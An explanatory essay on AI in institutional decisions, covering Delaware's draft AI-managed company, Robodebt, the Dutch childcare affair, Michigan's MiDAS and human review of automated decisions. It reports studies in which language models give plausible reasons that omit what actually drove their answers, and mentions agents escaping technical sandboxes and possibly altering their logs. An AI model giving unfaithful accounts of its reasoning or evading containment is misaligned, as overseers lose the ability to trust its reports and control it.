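A claimant who has lost her benefit wants to know what caused the decision, but she also wants the agency to justify it so that she can contest it. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), American courts will uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it made the decision, so its lawyers can't come up with better ones later. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer explains in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that stating a reason also affects other cases. An office that says it stopped someone's benefit because she missed two appointments has committed itself, at least to some extent, to treating everyone else who misses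 two appointments the same way.

A language model can write a fluent letter of reasons for every decision, but the reasons may have little to do with what produced the decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the right answer was always (A). This made the models pick (A) more often, and the plausible arguments they wrote for it almost never mentioned the pattern. Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), adding hints to the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Newer models may do better, but an agency would have to test the one it uses.

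People are also unreliable at explaining their own decisions. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about quality, and none of them mentioned position. A caseworker's letter may likewise misstate why she made her decision.

So whether a model's stated reasons count as the institution's can't depend entirely on whether they describe the real cause. When a minister signs a letter that a junior official drafted, the reasons in it are still the department's, because the department will defend them, apply them to similar cases and reverse the decision if they turn out to be false. An institution could treat a model's letters the same way, but if no human reads them before they go out, it would have to announce in advance that they bind it. Air Canada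 had to honour its chatbot's words even though it had never agreed to be bound by them, so it would not be strange for an institution to agree to this deliberately.

A letter explaining why a claimant lost her benefits may cite missed appointments when her postcode made the difference. If software made the decision, an auditor can run the same case again with a different postcode and see whether the result changes. Caseworkers can't be tested this way, because they can't forget a claimant and decide her case afresh. The claimant can't run the software test herself, so someone outside the institution needs access to the system. She may also think that two missed appointments are a bad reason to leave anyone without money. Rerunning the case won't help with that objection, so she also needs to reach a person who can change the rule.

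### Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware may soon test a company without human managers. The state matters because so many firms have their legal home there, including 68% of the Fortune 500 in 2022, according to *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), an analysis by the Canadian law firm Fasken. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) announced the plan in July. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, which encodes law and regulation into AI systems and is the state's partner in the project.

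The plan is not yet law. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, still described it as a proposal on 19 November. Fasken wrote on 30 November that the bill was waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027. The bill would need a three-fifths majority in both houses.

Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, would have one owner, called the member, and an AI agent as its manager. The company could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The member would choose the agent and could change its training. The member would also have to put in enough cash to start the company and keep it "adequately capitalized", which includes being able to pay its debts when they fall due and having assets that exceed its liabilities by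 at least an amount the secretary of state sets. The member couldn't take money out if that would leave the company with too little.

Because software may have no knowledge or intentions in the legal sense, the draft would have a court presume that the agent and the company know any fact the agent holds or can derive from its training. The court would also presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. The bookkeeping company therefore couldn't defend itself by saying nobody there knew about the new tax rule. But these presumptions apply to the company and its agent, and they don't make the member responsible.

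Under the draft, as in other limited companies, the member would not normally owe the company's debts. It would lose some of this protection if the company was short of capital when it did the harm. Even if the company had enough capital, the member would be liable if it used the company for fraud or a willful violation of law, or let the company do business that the member knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. A violation counts as willful even if the member did not know that the conduct was illegal but should have.

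An AIC could exist only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can exempt companies from some of its rules. A committee would decide which companies may take part. Its ten voting members would include Delaware's secretary of state, attorney general and chief justice, or their delegates. The committee could waive regulations and licensing requirements, but not criminal or consumer protection law, and an agency that administers a rule could veto its waiver. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the sandbox would close after 30 months. The secretary of state could suspend a company immediately. Neither rejected applicants nor people who thought an admitted company was dangerous could appeal the committee's decision.

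Before dealing with a customer, the AIC would have to disclose who its member is, that the law limits the member's liability, that the state doesn't endorse the product, when the trial ends and where to complain. Under this draft, only companies and other organisations can be customers during the trial, but an AIC could still injure individuals. If an AIC defamed someone in a report for a client, for example, that person would have received no disclosure and agreed to nothing.

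An injured customer would have mixed success in getting an explanation. The Delaware General Assembly draft requires the agent to make a signed record of every action it takes, and the member to keep the records for at least two years after the test, but it doesn't require the agent to record its reasons. Only the member has a general right to see the company's records. State officials can inspect them, but what they obtain is not open to the public. A customer would probably have to sue in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, and ask for the records there. The customer therefore has an actor to hold accountable and a forum in which to do it, but little information to present there.

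### How much the customers would recover

Suppose the bookkeeping company is an AIC with $200,000 and no insurance. Its 1,000 customers have lost $1.5 million between them. If they share the $200,000 equally, each gets $200, or about 13 cents for each dollar lost.

If the state had also required a $1 million bond, a bonding company would have promised to pay the customers up to that amount if the AIC couldn't. The customers would then share $1.2 million, so each would get $1,200, or 80 cents on the dollar. A $1.3 million bond would have paid them in full.

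An ordinary limited company with the same $200,000 would also pay 13 cents. Delaware doesn't generally require such companies to hold any minimum capital, and their owners don't have to add money after a disaster. The customers could ask a court to "pierce the veil" and make the owner pay. Open Casebook's *Limited Liability* (2025) explains that the owner must have dominated the company and used it to commit some injustice. It is hard to predict when a court will pierce the veil, and Barnard and Oh's *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil* (2026) says that the doctrine lacks coherence and consistency.

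The AIC's customers might do better. The draft requires the member to add capital whenever the company needs it, and lets creditors enforce this duty. The company now owes $1.5 million. If the minimum amount is $200,000, it needs assets of more than $1.7 million to be adequately capitalized again. The member would therefore have to pay in just over $1.5 million, and every customer could then recover in full.

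The drafters probably didn't mean this, because it would remove most of the member's limited liability. Another section protects the member from paying the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide which section takes precedence. Even if the customers won, the member might itself be a company with little money, and the draft doesn't require the people or firms behind it to guarantee anything.

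| Money available to the customers | Total | Each customer gets | Cents on the dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200,000 in an ordinary limited company | $200,000 | $200 | 13 |
| $200,000 in an AIC whose member adds nothing | $200,000 | $200 | 13 |
| The same AIC with a $1 million bond | $1,200,000 | $1,200 | 80 |
| The same AIC if its member must cover the losses | $1,500,000 | $1,500 | 100 |

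These figures exclude legal costs, which could change them significantly. The draft requires an AIC to cover many of its member's costs in lawsuits about the company, and that money would come out of the same $200,000.

Capital also affects how careful the owner is. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who can't pay for all the harm they might do have too little reason to prevent it. Suppose testing the agent properly would cost $50,000 and reduce the chance of the tax disaster from 10% to 2%. The test would save customers an expected $120,000 (8% of $1.5 million), so it is worth doing. But an owner who can lose only the $200,000 in the company would save an expected $16,000, and will skip the test if money is all she cares about. If the bonding company can recover its $1 million from her, she stands to lose $1.2 million. The test would then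 save her an expected $96,000, which gives her reason to pay for it.

Insurance can do something similar if insurers charge less for agents that have passed good tests. An article on Technical.ly made an early version of this case for AI-run companies, noting that businesses usually expect one another to carry liability insurance, which would give the agent an incentive to understand and comply with the law. The June draft allows an AIC to buy insurance but doesn't require it, and includes no bond. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* describes the AIC as an entirely new challenge for insurers of company directors and officers.

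Insurers might also refuse some of the claims customers most need them to pay. Liability policies often exclude harm that the insured person intended, and the draft presumes that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions. This presumption helps customers win in court, but it could also let the insurer avoid paying them, unless the policy or the final law dealt with this. Many AICs might also run on the same model and make the same mistake in the same week, which would be expensive for an insurer that covered many of them.

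The remaining difference is that an ordinary company has a human manager. If she had lied to the customers about checking their returns, they could sue her personally, her employer could dismiss her, and a prosecutor might charge her. She probably wouldn't have $1.3 million, but knowing these risks might have deterred her from lying. Bonds and insurance can replace the money she might have paid and some of the caution that comes from fear of losing money, but not the fear of prison or disgrace. The customers would also have nobody to blame except the people behind the member.

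### The dispute over Delaware's plan

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will run businesses whatever the law says. If they are right, a ban would just push the activity offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. A legal form would give injured people a known company to sue, with money in it and a record of what it did. Delaware's proposed trial would also show legislators how such companies behave before they decide on permanent rules. According to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*, the plan builds on a 2023 paper, co-written by Nay, which argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly stops an AI from running a company already.

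Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that developed the plan, told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that agents are already making transactions and that no one is clearly accountable when things go wrong. The claim about accountability seems overstated, because a firm that uses an agent in its own business is normally accountable for it, as Air Canada was for its chatbot. His point is stronger for software that nobody admits to owning. But an AIC must have a named member, so the people who run such software anonymously are the least likely to apply.

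The people behind the plan also give different accounts of what the form is for. "We're not trying to shield liability," Patibanda-Sanchez said, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, adding that the aim was to define where liability falls. But the bill's main drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that companies would have an incentive to join the trial because they could test an autonomous business with a liability shield. Both statements can be true, because a rule that places liability on the AIC also takes most of it off the owner. Whether this is a good exchange depends largely on how much money the AIC has to hold, which the draft leaves to the secretary of state.

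Several law professors doubt that anyone needs the new form. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania said it "seems like a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told WHYY that there was no overall plan for dealing with the harm AI-run companies might do. Andrew Baker of the University of California thinks the most likely outcome is an overly generous liability shield without a good policy reason for it, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. The criticism is fair, because a firm can already put an AI agent to work in an ordinary limited company that it owns. For the firm, the AIC mainly removes the need for a human manager.

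Fasken gives the fullest account of the critics' worries. People in business avoid wrongdoing largely because they could lose their job, reputation or freedom, and an AI manager faces none of these risks. The draft excludes only banking, although other businesses could do more damage than their capital would cover. When Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz about an AIC running a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough" and added that he didn't think a company would do it. Fasken asks whether the state should require insurance or a parent company's guarantee, and who would take over an AIC's contracts if officials shut it down. It also doubts that a log is good evidence if the agent might be able to alter it, and recent incidents have made that concern more pressing.

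Those incidents also worried Stephanie Hansen, a state senator, who told WHYY that people "don't have a handle on this right now". Callahan replied that the agents in the news had escaped from technical sandboxes, which are sealed computer environments, whereas Delaware's sandbox is a set of legal rules. He likened the two to a firewall and a fire code, and said nobody scraps the fire code when a fire gets through a wall. The comparison is right but incomplete, because a fire code is also supposed to keep people from relying on walls that don't work. The committee could refuse any applicant that can't show it is able to stop its agent. The draft only requires applicants to swear that they can.

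Delaware has a financial reason to be generous to AICs. Companies with their legal home in the state pay it more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit" to it. At the draft's rate of $1,000 a year, 10,000 AICs would pay $10 million in annual tax, about half a percent of what companies pay now. Delaware may benefit more from remaining the place where companies want to be, as Texas and Nevada compete for them.

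TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer on 26 October asking for documents about the plan. Comer was concerned that it could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts, and that hidden interests might use the state's rules to lock out competitors. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency* reports that he asked for communications going back to January 2025, including officials' AI chat logs, and set a deadline of 9 November. The state had earlier declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai or what agreements they had. None of this shows that the firm influenced the bill improperly. But the public can't yet see how the state and Norm Ai designed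 the plan, even though Delaware's case for the AIC depends partly on making the conduct of AI agents visible.

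## Comparing the errors of human officials and automated systems

An institution is easier to justify when it makes fewer mistakes, and the usual argument for automation starts from how many mistakes officials make. Officials treat similar cases differently, some are biased, and a few take bribes. They are also slow. At the end of 2024, more than 3.5 million cases were waiting in the American immigration courts, and a refugee with a good claim could wait years to learn whether she could stay.

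### How much human decisions vary

The outcome of an asylum case in US immigration courts can depend greatly on which judge hears it. *Asylum* (2016), a study by the US Congress's audit office (GAO) of 595,795 applications, estimated how much the chance of success varied between judges for applicants who were alike in every respect the auditors could measure. It varied by 57 percentage points for applicants who first asked for asylum before an immigration judge, usually to avoid deportation, and by 47 points for those who had applied to the government on their own initiative. Judges in New York granted asylum to 66% of people who had applied on their own initiative, while judges in Atlanta and Omaha granted it to fewer than 5%.

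The auditors had no data on the merits of each claim, so part of this variation may come from the cases themselves. Comparing judges in the same court reduces this problem, but large differences remain. TRAC, a research organisation that compiles court data, found that judges in San Francisco granted between 4.8% and 97.1% of applications over the six years to August 2025. But caseloads can differ even within a court. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) mentions applicants' nationality, whether they have a lawyer and whether they are in detention.

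Researchers can rule out differences between cases by giving many judges the same case. In a study published in 1981, 208 US federal judges read 16 invented criminal cases and chose a sentence for each. All the judges chose prison in only three of the cases.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discuss this study in *Noise* (2021). They call unwanted variation between judgements "noise", and they use "bias" for an average error in one direction. A standard formula in statistics combines the two:

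mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a claimant should get $100 a week. If half the caseworkers in an office would award her $90 and the other half $110, their bias is zero, their noise is 10, and their mean squared error is 100. A program that always awards $95 has a bias of −5 and no noise, so its mean squared error is 25. By this measure the program is better, even though it underpays everyone.

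In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), Sunstein argues that algorithms remove noise, because the same inputs always produce the same output, and that they can also reduce bias. His main example is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on bail decisions in New York. They couldn't see what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they relied on differences in how strict judges were with similar cases. They estimated that the program could have jailed about 42% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. Judges had given too much weight to the current charge and released some high-risk defendants whose latest offence was minor. This was a simulation, so it doesn't show how real judges would have used the program.

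Sunstein's point about noise also applies less to language models, which can answer the same question differently on different days. And a consistent answer can still be wrong. A program trained on San Francisco's asylum decisions might give similar applicants the same result, but nobody knows which of the court's judges it should follow.

Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022) that human decision-making is also a kind of algorithm, and that tiredness, poor memory and prejudice impair it. They think a government should therefore compare software with the flawed human process it would replace, rather than with an ideal official. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 10% of claims and a program wrongly refuses 5%, someone who objects to the program's error rate needs to explain why the caseworkers' higher rate was better.

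This is a sensible test, though it can make software look better than it should when the existing office is bad because the government has underfunded it. In that case, the comparison should include hiring more caseworkers. The test also counts against automation when the software performs worse than the officials did.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's welfare department had long compared the income that benefit recipients declared with what their employers told the tax office. Officers reviewed the files with the largest differences, about 20,000 a year. They checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt, which began with trials in 2015, replaced most of this work with a calculation. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, investigated the scheme, and barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission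 Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the Commission's overview.

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax data often gave only a total for the year. If a recipient didn't explain the mismatch, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights and charged them for any apparent overpayment. Imagine a student who earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. The system averages her income to A$500 a fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100, the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$2,600. It then adds the scheme's 10% penalty and charges her A$2,860.

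Recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. Some confirmed online that the annual total was correct, and nobody warned them that the system would then average it. In the trials, only about 40% of people had made contact. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. Estimates of the number harmed depend on who counts as a victim. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the Royal Commission, puts the number of people with illegitimate debts at about 433,000, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. Mothers testified that their sons had killed themselves after receiving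 debt notices, according to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh.

Many people objected to averaging. In late 2014 the social services department's own lawyers warned that it might not be lawful. The cabinet proposal a few months later didn't mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. The main association of welfare charities wrote to the minister in December 2016. Members of the appeals tribunal cancelled debts because averaging couldn't prove them, but the department corrected only those cases and went on averaging for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore. A law firm's draft advice of August 2018 said averaging was not permissible, and the department never asked for a final version.

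Two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court. The government settled the first case by recalculating the debt as zero. The Solicitor-General then advised in September 2019 that averages alone couldn't establish a debt, and in November the minister announced that the government would stop relying on them.

This history supports Livermore's view that officials can see what is wrong with an order, but their objections failed because senior staff could hide them. It also shows that the error lay in the rule. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme that relied on the same tax data, so staff who followed the rule would have raised false debts too. Software let the department raise them against far more people and removed the officer who used to call the employer. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends, among other measures, consulting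 frontline staff about new programmes and publishing the rules that automated systems apply, so that outside experts can check them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Officials made most of the damaging decisions when Dutch families were falsely accused of cheating on childcare benefits. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh attribute the accusations to a system that learned from data, and say that about 35,000 families faced them in 2021. The accusations were made earlier, and 2021 is the year the government resigned over the affair. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report from December 2020, criticised the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts.

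From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to give each application a risk score. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores by hand, without knowing why they had scored highly. The data protection authority found in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Separately, fraud investigators who suspected a childcare agency would stop payments to all the parents who used it, often without evidence against any particular parent.

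The tax authority then applied a harsh rule to the parents it investigated. A parent who couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs had to return the entire year's benefit. Someone who received €10,000 and was missing receipts for €200 could owe €10,000. A biased risk score would have done much less damage if such a parent had owed only €200. Families lost their homes, and the authorities took more than 2,000 children from affected families into care, although this total includes any children who would have been taken into care anyway.

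Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in March 2017 that it had treated one group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her managers ignored the advice. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's investigation of these parents that August, and journalists and two members of parliament kept asking questions. Parents could appeal to human judges, but this didn't help most of them because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

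### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made some fraud findings by software alone and others with an investigator, so its records allow a rough comparison. From October 2013, a system called MiDAS compared what claimants and their employers had reported. When the reports differed, it could issue a fraud finding "without any human intervention", as Steve Gray, a lawyer who represented claimants, told Michigan Public (2015). The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. In 2014 the agency made over 26,000 fraud findings, more than five times the yearly average.

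Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin who had a part-time job that paid her every two weeks. The agency wanted weekly figures, so she divided each payslip by two. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, the numbers didn't match, and MiDAS classified the discrepancy as fraud. She needed a year and a half to clear her name. The agency made much the same mistake when it spread wages evenly over three months and accused people of working in weeks when they hadn't.

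Many accounts, including one by the University of Michigan (2024), give the system's error rate as 93%. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that this figure comes from an early check of only some of the cases. The final review, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered all the findings that claimants had not appealed. The numbers of reversals in the table are calculated from the final review's percentages.

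| Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

Findings that involved an investigator were wrong about half as often. This doesn't prove that the investigators halved the error rate, because the cases that reached them may have had stronger evidence of fraud to begin with. And 44% is still a terrible result. The reason seems to be that investigators often worked with the same bad figures. In an interim review of the cases with staff involvement, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals to averaged wages. (Experiments on human reviewers give better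 evidence about how often they catch a machine's mistakes.)

In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received money she wasn't entitled to but hadn't intended to cheat. MiDAS was therefore often right that there had been an overpayment but wrong to call it fraud, which depends on the claimant's intent. It had no good way to distinguish someone who lied from someone who made an honest mistake, such as dividing a payslip by two.

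The agency ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after claimants and their lawyers complained publicly and sued in federal court. It agreed to refund $20.8 million. In 2024, claimants in a separate lawsuit won a $20 million settlement after nearly nine years.

All three systems were much simpler than current AI. Robodebt divided one number by another, MiDAS compared records, and the Dutch model calculated a risk score. Their error rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a language model would be wrong. A language model could have read the student's payslips, or asked Martin how often her employer paid her. But the officials who kept any mention of income averaging out of the cabinet proposal could also have told a language model to average incomes.

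### Language models as judges

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025), the best-known comparison of a language model with human decision-makers, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the decision under appeal followed precedent. The judges responded to the defendant's character more than to precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored his character, as law students had done in the same experiment.

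Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like a judge, for example by telling it to consider sympathy or to predict how a panel of judges would rule, but nothing worked. Their summary of the study, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), concludes that the model's formalism is "deeply embedded" in its architecture. That goes too far, since they tested one model with a limited number of prompts, and further training might change the behaviour. The summary, most of which Claude wrote, also suggests that AI could be useful where emotion might cloud a judge's decision, but Posner and Saran added a note that they doubt there are many such cases.

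In a later experiment, the models had to decide which state's law applied to a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. The models made no mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. But the researchers counted any departure from the law as an error. Some legal standards allow discretion, so a judge who departed from the expected answer may have had a good reason.

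Posner doesn't want AI judges despite these results. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked. He thinks judges respond to considerations that they leave out of their written opinions, such as whether a result is fair. A model trained on those opinions would therefore miss part of how judges decide cases. This is plausible, but the experiments can't establish whether responding to such considerations makes the judges better. Someone who believes that a war criminal's pleasant character should make no difference to his appeal will think GPT-4o did better than the judges.

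Strict formalism may be more of an advantage in benefit decisions, because two people with the same income should get the same amount whatever the caseworker thinks of them. It might have prevented Robodebt. Australian law required the department to use actual fortnightly income, so a system that followed the statute would not have averaged annual income across fortnights. The outcome would have depended largely on whether the department gave the system the statute or its own instructions.

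There is less evidence about how current models would do this work. In *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), researchers at Georgetown University tested whether language models could explain American rules on food aid and Medicaid and turn them into computer code. General chatbots gave unreliable answers, which improved when the researchers supplied the official policy documents. The study tested whether the models knew the rules, which is only part of deciding a claim, and models have improved since. A government could get better evidence, and the comparison that Coglianese and Lai recommend, by having caseworkers and a model separately decide the same old files after an independent panel had established the right answers.

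### Equal error rates, unequal harm

Comparing error rates wouldn't settle whether officials or automated systems are better, because the same number of errors can do different amounts of harm. Suppose an office has 10,000 claimants and gets 1% of its decisions wrong each year, so that 100 people lose money they are owed. If caseworkers make these mistakes at random, a particular claimant has a one in a million chance of losing money three years in a row. If software always misreads the income of people with two employers, the same 100 people lose money every year until someone fixes the software. These people are also likely to have other things in common, such as low pay, so the errors could amount to discrimination even if the average error rate is low.

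Software can also make mistakes much faster. After its full launch in September 2016, Australia's Robodebt scheme sent about 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files officers used to review in a year. At that rate, a wrong rule that goes unnoticed for ten weeks affects 200,000 people. They all need help at once, and the department running Robodebt had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

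On the other hand, a mistake that affects many people in the same way is easier to find and correct. An auditor who looks at the 100 wrong decisions together will soon notice that everyone affected has two employers, and one change to the software will correct all 100 decisions. Caseworkers' random mistakes have no such pattern, so most of them may never be found. An asylum seeker in San Francisco sees only her own judge, and it took statistics on thousands of cases to show how much the outcome depended on which judge heard the case.

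But noticing a shared mistake doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct it. The press was widely reporting false debts within four months of Robodebt's full launch, yet the averaging continued for almost three more years, and the government changed course only when it faced defeat in court. Cancelling the debt of one person who appealed cost little, whereas admitting that the rule was wrong meant writing off A$1.751 billion.

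Many human officials can also make the same mistake at once. In June 2026, American immigration judges denied 94% of asylum cases, according to TRAC. The Trump administration had fired many judges and appointed others, but many who stayed also began denying more cases. Of 130 judges who decided cases throughout the 2021 to 2026 fiscal years, three-quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, and their denial rates rose by an average of 33 percentage points. The later decisions weren't necessarily wrong, because the law, the policies and the applicants may all have changed. But the shift shows that a government can move hundreds of human deciders in the same direction, so their mistakes aren't always as scattered as in the example of the 10,000 claimants.

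An institution can limit the harm from a shared mistake by trying a system on a small group first. In the last stage of its trial, Robodebt's online system covered around 1,000 people, but the department went on to send 20,000 notices a week without properly evaluating its earlier trials. If officers had first compared those 1,000 cases with payslips, they would probably have found that many of the debts didn't exist.

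## Whether a human reviewer catches the errors

Institutions also try to limit mistakes by having a person check the software's decisions before they take effect. In the imaginary licence office, the clerk can notice that a driver has already paid a fine only if she can phone him or compare the database with something else, such as his receipt. Michigan's fraud investigators often worked from the same bad wage figures as the software, so they were poorly placed to catch its mistakes.

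The clerk also needs enough time to look, enough knowledge of the rules to recognise a mistake, and the authority to overrule the software. Overruling it mustn't put her at a disadvantage. If her manager expects 30 files an hour, and each reversal means filling in a form and explaining herself to a supervisor, she will soon learn that it is easier to approve.

### What two minutes of review can achieve

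Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions a day for a benefits office and gets 50 of them wrong. Reviewers spend two minutes on each decision, which takes about 33 hours of staff time, or more than four people working all day. They catch 30% of the errors, which is 15, and wrongly overturn 1% of the 950 correct decisions, which is nine or ten. The office still ends the day with about 45 errors, 35 that the reviewers missed and about 10 that they introduced. Review has therefore taken roughly six hours of staff time for each error by which it reduced the total.

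Correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so mistakenly reversing a small share of the correct ones can cancel out the benefit of catching a much larger share of the wrong ones. If the reviewers wrongly overturned 2% of correct decisions, the office would end up with 54 errors, more than it had without review.

The same staff time could achieve more if reviewers checked only refusals. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 decisions are refusals, and 40 of the 50 errors are among them. Reviewers could then spend ten minutes on each refusal, long enough to phone the claimant. If this raises their catch rate to 60%, they catch 24 of the 40 errors and introduce one or two new ones.

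| Review | Staff time | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 hours | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Two minutes on every decision, 1% wrongly overturned | 33 hours | 15 | 9.5 | 44.5 |
| Two minutes on every decision, 2% wrongly overturned | 33 hours | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| Ten minutes on each refusal, 1% wrongly overturned | 33 hours | 24 | 1.6 | 27.6 |

The totals count all errors equally, though some do more harm than others. A reviewer who wrongly overturns a refusal gives money to someone who doesn't qualify, while one who misses a wrong refusal may leave a family unable to pay rent. An office could reasonably accept several wrong payments to correct one wrong refusal. These catch rates are also invented, so a real office would have to measure its own.

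### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. It can make people follow bad advice and miss problems the machine didn't flag. Linda Skitka and colleagues tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) by having students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students without an automated aid responded to 97% of the events they were meant to notice. Those with a reliable but imperfect aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to flag.

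Rare errors are also harder to spot than common ones. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search for tools in cluttered images resembling airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Improving the software could therefore make reviewers worse at finding its remaining errors.

Experiments on official decisions have had more mixed results. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more willing to accept a prediction of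 poor performance if the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that faces negative stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, and it occurred with both the algorithm and the expert.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the then-recent childcare benefits affair had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade. Even if officials trust an algorithm no more than an expert, they may still miss the mistakes of either.

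*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports a study of 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. About a third had no AI, another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

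The professionals followed the fair and discriminatory models equally. Those without AI tended to favour women, but those with the discriminatory model favoured men. The professionals often overrode the software. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals overrode the fair model partly to pick the kind of applicant they already preferred. In the Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

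The experiment gave participants little reason to correct the discrimination, however. They earned more when the people they chose performed well, and the discriminatory model predicted performance more accurately than the fair one. In later interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair. A reviewer may therefore see that a recommendation is discriminatory and approve it anyway, unless her employer has told her not to.

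*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often rejected correct advice. So people struggle to tell good advice from bad, rather than simply trusting machines too much. As a result, they catch fewer of the AI's errors and also overturn correct decisions.

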